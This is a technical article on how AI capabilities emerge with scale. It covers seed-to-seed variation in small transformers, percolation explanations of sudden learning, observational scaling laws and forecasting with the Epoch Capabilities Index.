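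Performance can still fall with scale on open-ended tasks for other reasons. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' prize-winning tasks, the model is told to ignore any instructions in the text that follows and is scored by its loss on the correct continuation. Performance improved with scale at first, then got worse in larger models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found a similar pattern in plain text prediction, but during training rather than across model sizes. On a set of tokens that a 6.7-billion-parameter model predicted worse as training went on, larger models also got worse, and only the 175-billion-parameter model later improved.

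*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with much larger ones on 1,485 standard questions. The smaller models did better on 115 of them, including 13 of 300 GSM8K problems, where the model writes out its answer. Hakim attributes this to the large models' long-winded answers. When told to be brief, the large models went from 13 points behind on those GSM8K problems to 8 points ahead. However, Hakim had picked the problems because the large models failed on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have improved their scores somewhat. The study also compares only two size groups, and it shows accuracy falling with size but not rising again.

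The clearest non-monotone curve outside multiple choice comes from small transformers trained to count. Researchers trained many copies of each model size from different random starting points, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that average accuracy fell over some ranges of size. It fell because a smaller share of the copies learned the task. Among the copies that did learn it, average accuracy kept rising with size. With only one model per size, as in most of the data on larger models, an unlucky starting point would look the same as a real decline in ability.

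## Training the same model many times: gradual averages and sudden individual runs

Luck in a single training run can look like a sudden leap or a decline in ability. A number called the random seed determines the network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Researchers can therefore train many copies of a network that differ only in their seed and count how many learn a task.

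Training many copies of the same small network is a fairly old practice. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports training about 15 copies of each model on each of 13 tasks. Often only a fraction of the copies generalised to longer inputs, and enlarging the model was the simplest way to improve results. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), widening a network raised the share of successful runs from 0% to 100% at some training-set sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* applies the same approach to the debate about emergence.

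### Hundreds of copies of one network

In the main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum backwards, with hints showing which digits belonged together. The researchers trained 200 copies of each size, varying the width in one series and the number of layers in another. By the usual estimate (12 × layers × width²), the models had roughly 0.3 million to 42 million parameters. For a second task, the researchers trained 250 copies of each size to count from one number to another, then tested them on longer stretches than those in training.

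At many sizes, the addition scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy also grew gradually, as did the average score of those runs, apart from a jump between two and three layers.

The researchers drew each conventional scaling curve by plotting one seed's run at every size. On the counting task, with the same data and settings, seed 93 gave the most abrupt of the 250 curves by the breakthroughness formula, and seed 205 gave the smoothest by the linearity formula. A curve jumps where runs at neighbouring sizes come from different clusters, and stays smooth as long as they come from one cluster that shifts gradually.

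These two curves are the extremes of 250, so they show what can happen but not how often. The same seed also produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve consists of one random draw per size.

Highly successful addition runs did appear suddenly, once the network was two attention heads wide (a head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use) or had three layers. The researchers call this the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common outcome only at larger sizes. By the estimate above, the two-head network had about 1.2 million parameters and the three-layer network about 9.4 million, so the threshold in N differs by a factor of about eight depending on the network's shape. An early workshop version, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), reports that depth affected the chance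 of success and width improved the average score of successful runs.

### Difficulty and discrimination across many runs

Suppose that a share q(N) of runs scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average score is

average = 0.05 + 0.85 q(N)

If q(N) = 1/(1 + (N50/N)^a), the average follows a logistic curve with a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.9. Difficulty is then the size at which half the runs succeed, and discrimination measures how fast that share grows with ln N. Neither number describes any individual model. With a = 1, the curve looks like this:

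| N / N50 | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 26.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% and 90% equally |
| 3 | 75% | 68.8% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

If a developer trains one model at each of these five sizes, there is a 61% chance that the results switch from failure to success once and never switch back. The developer's plot would then show a jump from 5% to 90% between neighbouring sizes, although the average rises gradually, with an 81-fold 10-90 range. There is a 38% chance that the plot includes at least one drop from 90% to 5% at a larger size.

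Such collapses would be a sign that luck matters. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show none, but this is only weak evidence against luck, because 62% of series would show none even if luck mattered. Its score of 55.5% on two-digit addition at 13 billion parameters is harder to reconcile with this simple version of the account, in which no run scores near the middle. A more realistic version would let the scores of successful runs improve with size, as they did in the addition experiment. The discrimination of the average would then reflect both the growing share of successful runs and their rising scores.

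If all runs of equal size had the same chance of success, as under a logistic curve in ln N, their scores on a 250-question test with an average of 47.5% would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. In the two-cluster example, the standard deviation at the midpoint is 42.5 points. Longer tests and repeated sampling would not reduce this spread, because the models themselves differ.

Estimating discrimination therefore takes many runs. With ten runs at a third of the midpoint size and ten at three times the midpoint size, an estimate of a = 1 has a standard error of about 0.47. With 200 runs at each size, the standard error falls to about 0.1.

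A gradual average can therefore hide abrupt changes, as it did when model families were pooled. But a family's advantage persists as its models grow, so a developer can expect a good training recipe to help at the next size. The developer can't expect the same of a good seed, because luck varies from run to run.

### Language models and continuous scores

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be very expensive, so the researchers started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds.

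When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. All copies of the larger model already did so at 10%.

These clusters mainly separate models that give a valid answer letter from models that do not. Giving a valid letter is a real skill, and Bhagia and colleagues had found that small models struggle with the letter format, but it is different from knowing the subjects in MMLU. Under the scoring rule that picks the most probable of the listed letters, a model that had not learned the format would score about 25%, so much of the gap in accuracy would probably disappear.

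The gap also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, so it did not come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. These losses formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training losses of the same models formed one smooth peak, so a developer watching them would not have noticed the split.

For addition, the researchers took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test, and the two clusters remained. They chose this measure because errors were rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. The measure is continuous, but it depends on the worst token, much as exact match does. The MMLU result did not need this measure, so it is better evidence against the view that the clusters come from the metric.

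A third experiment, on English grammar, shows that increasing model size can split runs into successes and failures rather than improving them all. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule gives a grammatical question. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70%, because the networks applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from similar, inconsistent models or from a mixture of models that score 100% and models that score 0%.

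### Sudden learning within a run

Many studies of sudden learning follow one model through training and plot results against the number of steps or the amount of data instead of ln N. They can still show whether a network acquires a skill all at once, and what it learns at that moment.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained a small transformer on an invented language. The language had a grammar and type constraints, which determine which properties each entity can have. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. There were 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. The model also had to unscramble sentences and write sentences containing given words.

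The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose from almost zero to perfect, and its performance on the other two tasks jumped soon afterwards. The loss dropped suddenly at the same point, so exact-match scoring did not create the jump. Much later, the model began to learn which descriptions fit which entities, but it improved at this only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

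Lubana and colleagues explain the last stage with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters in a network join up. If the training text shows that a man can walk, that a man can be stoic and that a lawyer can walk, the shared verb links the lawyer to the man, and a model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. All the pairings of entities with properties in the text form a network of such links. When there are few pairings, the network has only small, separate clusters, and the model can't infer pairings between one cluster and another. Above a threshold number of pairings, a single large cluster forms, and the model can infer many pairings it has never seen.

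For E entities and K properties, the threshold comes when the share of pairings seen is about

1/√(EK)

In one class of the invented language, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairings. The formula also implies that the training needed to reach the threshold grows with the square root of K, so four times as many properties should require twice as much training. The measured transition for descriptions followed this prediction. For unscrambling, the training needed grew as K to the power 1.5, and Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this.

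Percolation gives a threshold without a discontinuity. Just above the threshold, the large cluster grows from zero in proportion to the distance past it, so the predicted curve has a corner, as in Du and colleagues' formula for loss. The experiments used three seeds and varied the training data, so they don't show how the threshold changes with model size.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned Shakespeare one character at a time. Across five seeds, they found a reorganisation around steps 230 to 250 that was not visible in the loss. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspellings peaked and then fell sharply.

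Their main statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. They divided the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and compared the variance of the counts with their mean. The ratio fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and did the opposite for incorrect ones, which they interpret as a change from randomness to hidden order. But if each word is independently correct with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. A rising share of correct words would therefore produce both changes, even without hidden order. The study shows that spelling can change fairly quickly while the loss curve looks flat, but it doesn't establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Because it used only one model size, it also can't show how the change depends on scale.

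Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from ordinary language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. In the runs they examined, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved checkpoints. Late in training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1% of the run.

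The jump coincided with a change in which earlier tokens the attention heads selected. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the previous checkpoint, which reproduced most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that learning the patterns caused the jump.

### From learning times to a curve in model size

Baherwani and colleagues also found that larger models learned earlier on average, which suggests how sudden learning within runs could produce a gradual curve across sizes. Suppose that each run learns a skill all at once, at a time that depends on its seed, and that the median time falls with size as N^(−r). Suppose too that the logarithms of the learning times follow a logistic distribution with steepness k. The share of runs that have learned the skill when training stops is then

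q(N) = 1 / (1 + (N50/N)^(kr))

Discrimination, a, is therefore kr. With k = 2, the slowest of the middle 80% of runs takes nine times as long to learn as the fastest. With r = 0.5, a model four times as large learns twice as fast. These values give a = 1, a gentle curve, even though every run learns in an instant. Training all the models for twice as long would cut N50 to a quarter of its value.

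The curve is much steeper if seeds hardly affect the timing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) covers grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and generalises much later. The time of the change typically varied by only 8% across five seeds. That corresponds to k of about 23, and with the same r, the share of successes would rise from 10% to 90% over a 1.5-fold increase in size. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the point at which networks learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps across three seeds, but the networks still learned easy tasks before hard ones. The average may therefore be much more gradual for some skills than for others.

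### How much does luck matter in larger models?

On standard benchmarks, luck seems to have much less effect on total scores. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty Pythia runs, ten at each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues later used. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both of them 410-million-parameter models with spikes in loss during training. But runs with similar total scores agreed only moderately on individual questions, so an average over many questions can be stable even if chance affects which ones a model gets right.

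For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from about 0.2 points on HellaSwag to 2 points on COPA, which has only 100 questions. If half the runs had lacked a skill that decided a tenth of a benchmark's questions, that alone would have added a standard deviation of about 4 points, using the scores in the example above. There was no sign of such a split. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* cites this study to suggest that wide variation persists at larger scales, but these figures give that little support.

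*Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the order of the data fixed, although HellaSwag was again fairly stable. The seed can also affect what a model can learn later. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 copies of a small transformer on facts about the relative positions of cities, then taught each copy a new geometry task. The copies' original losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Most scored near the bottom of that range, with a tail of better runs, so the seed can have a large effect without producing two clusters.

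Clusters are probably unusually likely in the synthetic tasks. Each task tests a single skill that a network either learns or doesn't, and tests it beyond the training data. Large models are trained on far more varied text, and most benchmarks require many skills at once. For these models, clusters seem most likely on narrow tasks that depend on one skill, such as multi-digit addition or using a new answer format, which are also among the best-known examples of emergence.

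Madaan and colleagues' results on MMLU do not rule this out. Their ten models were still at chance when training stopped at 210 billion tokens. They also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its accuracy and the probability it gave the correct answer both jumped at about 800 billion tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, jumps like this mean that tests of an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model. With only one run, nobody can tell whether another seed would have jumped at the same point or much later. Training ten copies to 800 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took. That is too much for most university groups, but a large developer could easily do it, although tracing q(N) would require ten such runs at each of several model sizes.

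## Replacing parameter count with a measured capability: observational scaling laws and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Parameter count doesn't reflect the effects of luck, training data or later tuning, and the developers of the leading closed models don't publish it. Even among open models, size can be a very poor guide to capability. In scores that Epoch AI collected, Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, solved 54% of the word problems in GSM8K, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released ten months later, solved 82%.

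Scores also depend on computation at answer time. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and users can often set a maximum length for them. In the same collection of scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of a set of mock competition problems without this working and 78% with it. Its weights were the same both times, so no curve in ln N can account for the difference.

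Researchers can instead estimate a model's ability from its test results, as psychometricians do with students. Unlike parameter count, this estimate is not independent of the tests, but Kearns found that a model's scores on other tasks predict its performance on a given task much better than its size does.

### From eight benchmarks to three capabilities

Ruan and colleagues condensed the scores of their 77 open models on eight standard benchmarks into three principal components, each a weighted sum of the scores. The first component is a general score that gives most weight to GSM8K and MMLU. The second is high for models that are better at mathematics and programming than at choosing plausible endings in HellaSwag. The third mostly reflects programming.

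Call the components S₁, S₂ and S₃. For each new task, the fit finds the weights that turn them into an ability:

θ = w₀ + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

The predicted score is 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), with a small floor where needed to fit the data. The weight w₀ sets where the curve rises and the other weights set how steeply, so there are no separate difficulty and discrimination parameters. Each task has its own weights, so a programming task can depend on different capabilities from a language task.

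Within a model family, capability rises linearly with log compute, and Ruan and colleagues used this relation to express ability in units of compute. For every model, they calculated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same θ, and plotted scores against this Llama-2-equivalent compute. This method can also place models whose own compute is secret on the axis.

The choice of Llama 2 affects how steep the curves look. For each tenfold increase in compute, the first component rose by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but only by 0.13 in OPT, an older family. If this component alone determined success, a task whose success rate rose from 10% to 90% over a sixfold increase in Llama 2's compute would take a 6⁴-fold increase, or about 1,300-fold, in OPT's. Part of this gap is probably an artefact, because OPT models score near the floor on several of the eight benchmarks, where real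 gains barely change the component.

### Forecasts for four emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues then fitted the curves to weaker models on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and used them to predict the scores of stronger models. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, the weaker models were the 47 trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP). For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute and left GSM8K out of the capability measures.

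The figures below come from the published curves and errors. The score at the limit is the curve's value for a Llama 2 model trained with the largest amount of compute allowed in the fit. The errors are the typical gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual scores on the stronger models.

| Task | Midpoint, in Llama 2 FLOP | Discrimination per ln C | Score at the limit | Error using capabilities | Error using compute |
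|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 | 9% | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 | 2% | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10²² | 2.4 | 16% | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 | 18% | 10 | 35 |

Three of the four curves are gentle, with 10-90 ranges that span roughly an 80- to 160-fold increase in compute. Subtraction is much steeper, with a range of about sixfold. Since the Llama 2 models were all trained on the same number of tokens, these discriminations also hold per unit of ln N.

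When Ruan and colleagues fitted the same tasks against each model's actual training compute, the slopes were between a fifth and a half as steep, as one would expect from pooling model families. Measuring capability directly removes much of the scatter that pooling causes and reveals steeper curves.

A common objection to such forecasts is that the "weaker" models may already be past the threshold, in which case the fit only extends a rise already visible in the data. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for arithmetic. They lowered the compute limit for models in the fit because too many models under the original limit had nearly perfect scores, which made prediction trivial. On the subtraction curve, a Llama 2 model at the original limit would score 84%. The lower limit doesn't fully resolve the problem because it selects models by compute rather than score, so an efficiently trained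 small model can fall below it and still be good at arithmetic.

The objection is weaker for the Persian questions, where the curve is at only 2% at the limit. That forecast depended heavily on the logistic shape of the lower tail, and it still came within about 6 points. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024, later checked them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and report that the predictions held up. This is better evidence than splitting existing models into fitting and test sets, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit the newer models.

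The method also applies to chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues had called emergent because it helped only large models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with written-out reasoning and another to scores without it. The curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP of Llama 2 compute, where both are at 2%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the curves give 60% with the reasoning and 17% without. Neither curve has a jump or even a steep slope, but the technique would seem useless below the crossing point, and its benefit grows steadily above it.

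Ruan and colleagues also forecast how well models perform as agents, which act over many steps. They held out the top-scoring tenth of models, including GPT-4. Holding out models by score is a stricter test than holding them out by compute. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. Programming ability had the largest weight in both forecasts.

### One ability for 38 benchmarks

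Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single ability score that applies to every benchmark. They used the 2PL, treating each whole benchmark as one item, and wrote C for the model's ability θ, D for the benchmark's difficulty b, and α for its slope a. They fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but the benchmarks overlap enough to link them all. An old model and a new one may share no useful benchmark, because the old one fails all the hard ones and the new one passes all the easy ones. Models between them have scores on both kinds, which makes the two comparable.

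As in any such fit, one can shift or stretch the ability scale without changing the predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Each additional unit of ability therefore multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by about 2.7. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty midway between those two values, GPT-4 would score 11% and GPT-5 would score 89%.

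The fit used no information about model size, compute or release dates, yet the estimated ability of record-setting models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ability also correlated with an outside measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. A line fitted to about 60% of the models accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

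The formula reproduces scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Across all the data, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is rather large for a model with 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores.

Ho and colleagues also tried a piecewise linear curve, which stays at 0 up to some ability, rises steadily and then stays at 1. It fitted as well as the logistic (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Scores for whole benchmarks evidently don't show whether the rise starts abruptly or smoothly, so a good logistic fit here is not evidence against a threshold.

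### The current index and its trend

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index values for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores 0. Where it knows the error rate of the questions, it also sets the highest attainable score to 1. If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the best one.

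Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. The scale is now set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. The paper's rate of 0.55 units a year would be about 13 points a year.

The latest estimate is close to that. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later received a value of 166, which the trend line reaches in late September 2026.

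The size of the acceleration depends on how one divides the data. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Ho and colleagues also found that the rate of progress roughly doubled around then, but their test falsely detected acceleration in 38% of simulations with a steady trend. For a forecast, the recent rate matters more than the date of the break.

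### Slope as sensitivity

A benchmark's slope, or discrimination, is how sensitive its score is to a small difference in ability. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 per index point, and WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

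A steep benchmark separates models well only near its own difficulty. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI gives about seven times as much information as WeirdML about the ability of a model at 145.4. More than about 18 points above or below that, WeirdML gives more, because ARC-AGI scores are close to 0 or 100%.

Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the difficulties of a benchmark's questions are spread. By the earlier formula for averaging questions, a slope of a implies that difficulty has a standard deviation of at most about 1.6/a. That limit is roughly 8 index points for ARC-AGI, or about six months of recent progress, and 20 points for WeirdML, or about a year and a half. The actual spread may be smaller, because gentle curves for individual questions would also flatten the benchmark's curve.

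Using a single ability scale also flattens the curve, much as pooling model families does. For example, models with the same index value can differ in programming ability, so the slope of a programming benchmark tends to understate how abruptly models acquire that skill.

### Difficulty estimated from low scores

The newest benchmarks have few high scores, and Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Low scores only loosely constrain a benchmark's difficulty and slope. The ten most able models in their data were all within about 0.2 units of one another. For example, two models with abilities of 2.3 and 2.5 would score 2.0% and 3.0% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4.25, and 2.0% and 4.3% on one with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.27.

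The standard error of such scores on 300 questions is about one percentage point, so the data could not reliably distinguish the two curves, even though their difficulties differ by almost one unit, or nearly 1.8 years at the estimated trend. Errors in the estimated difficulty are mostly upward, because scores near zero rule out a low difficulty but not a very high one.

Faulty questions have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. If no model can get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score is 57%, and a model reaches 50% only when it solves 88% of the sound problems. Fitting a curve with a wrongly assumed ceiling of 100% would place the midpoint at that model's capability, about 2/a too high, where a is the slope. With a slope of 0.2 per index point, the error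 is 10 points, or more than eight months of progress. Epoch AI now corrects for known errors for this reason.

### A worked forecast

A forecast combines a benchmark's curve with the trend in ability. Let θ₀ be the ability of the best model today and r the yearly gain. After t years the best model has an ability of θ₀ + rt, and its expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−ar(t − t50)))

where t50 = (b − θ₀)/r is the time until the score reaches 50%. The score is thus a logistic curve in time with a slope of ar. Going from 10% to 90% takes ln 81/(ar) years, and with r = 0.55 this is almost exactly 8/a. Difficulty sets the date of the midpoint but has no effect on how long the rise takes.

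Take GPT-5's 2.65 in August 2025 as the starting point, and a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.2. The expected score is 10% at the start, 50% a year later and 90% after two years. The next table changes the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Score at start | Score after one year | Years to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 3.2, r = 0.55 | 10% | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
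| Slower trend, r = 0.45 | 10% | 40% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Faster trend, r = 0.67 | 10% | 62% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Harder benchmark, b = 3.4 | 5% | 31% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Gentler slope, a = 2 | 25% | 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| a = 2 and b = 3.75 | 10% | 25% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| a = 8 and b = 2.93 | 10% | 90% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The two trends, taken from the ends of the 95% confidence interval, move the midpoint by only two or three months, while an error of 0.2 in difficulty moves it by more than four months.

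The last two rows are the most realistic kind of error. A forecaster usually knows the present score well, so a wrong slope forces a compensating error in the difficulty. The curves with slopes of 2 and 8 both match today's 10%, but they predict 25% and 90% a year from now. A present score of P₀ implies that

t50 = ln((1 − P₀)/P₀) / (ar)

A percentage error in either the slope or the trend therefore causes roughly the same percentage error in the waiting time. The confidence interval for the trend implies a standard error of about 10%. If the slope has a standard error of 25%, which would be quite good for a new benchmark, and the two errors are independent, the waiting time has a standard error of 27%. That is about three months on a one-year forecast and ten months on a three-year one.

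The same calculation works for the two real benchmarks, using Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. The frontier passed their shared difficulty of 145.4 in April 2025. Scoring 90% on ARC-AGI requires an index value of 155.9, which the trend reached in January 2026. Scoring 90% on WeirdML requires 172.9, which the trend reaches in March 2027. The 90% interval for record-setting models includes that level from October 2026 until about July 2027. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the slope and difficulty.

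The forecast for WeirdML may well be too early, because progress on it has not followed the general trend. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found one in three of them. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML results, fitted a single straight line best. The benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Only about a year of the results came from before reasoning models, so the test could also have missed an acceleration.

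These curves show change over time, which is different from change with scale. Within three Llama families, Ho and colleagues estimated that ability rises by an average of 0.168 per unit of ln C. The benchmark with a slope of 4 therefore has a discrimination of 0.67 per unit of ln C, and raising its score from 10% to 90% would take about 700 times the compute. The estimates for individual families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which correspond to 9,400 and 240 times the compute.

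The rise takes only two years in the example because training methods improve along with compute. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year to better methods, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The remaining 0.25 would correspond to compute growing about 4.4-fold a year. A benchmark can therefore go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved within a couple of years even if performance rises very gradually with scale.

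### Coding, vision and a single score

Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which the single ability estimate predicted models' scores poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

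They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general ability, and the second was high for models that are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, as is common among Claude models.

Epoch AI has since added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics value of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general value of 160. The differences can change which model comes first. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these values:

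| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra is ahead overall but behind on software. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 166 and a slope of 0.2, its predicted score would be 50% using its general value and 69% using its mathematics value. A forecast for a specialised benchmark should therefore use the matching index if there is one. The trend should also come from that index, because a constant gap between two skills shifts the midpoint, but a widening gap also changes the slope over time.

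Some important abilities may not show up on any of these scales. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest values on the index. This result is consistent with the index, which has no maximum and covers only what its benchmarks measure. It does make it hard to draw conclusions about jobs from a high value.

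### What the intervals cover

The error bars in the 2025 paper show how far one can move a single ability or difficulty before the error of the whole fit rises by 5%. They indicate which estimates rest on little data, but they are not confidence intervals and give no probability that the true value lies inside them.

The current index has 90% intervals. In Epoch AI's analysis of the trend, they come from refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), a difference too small to rank them with any confidence. The interval is much wider for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, an early small model, at 47 to 78.

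Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. The uncertainty about the true gap between them spreads to all the other models instead. If the true gap were 10% smaller than estimated, a model 12 points above GPT-5 would move up by more than a point. This is one reason intervals tend to widen away from the two anchors. Another is the lack of data on old models.

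All of these intervals assume that the model is right, and they exclude error from treating ability as a single number or from the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. However, the overall trend hardly depends on the selection. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with random benchmarks left out, the median was 0.54 units a year and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

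They also checked whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks distorts the scale. Ability estimates based on benchmarks that leading developers report were 0.12 units higher than estimates based on other benchmarks, a gap equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could be due to chance.

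It is harder to establish that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equal spacing depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. One could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the curves to match and predict exactly the same scores. The change from 6 to 14 points a year could therefore partly reflect the choice of scale, and an uncertainty interval would not reveal this. The length of tasks that models can complete, which has a natural unit in human working time, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. This is some evidence that the acceleration is not just a product of the scale.

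The interval for ability does not cover all the error in predicting a single score. The 2025 fit typically misses by 10 points even with the best available estimates of ability, slope and difficulty. Near the midpoint of a benchmark with a slope of 4, a 10-point miss is equivalent to 0.1 units of ability, or about two months of progress.
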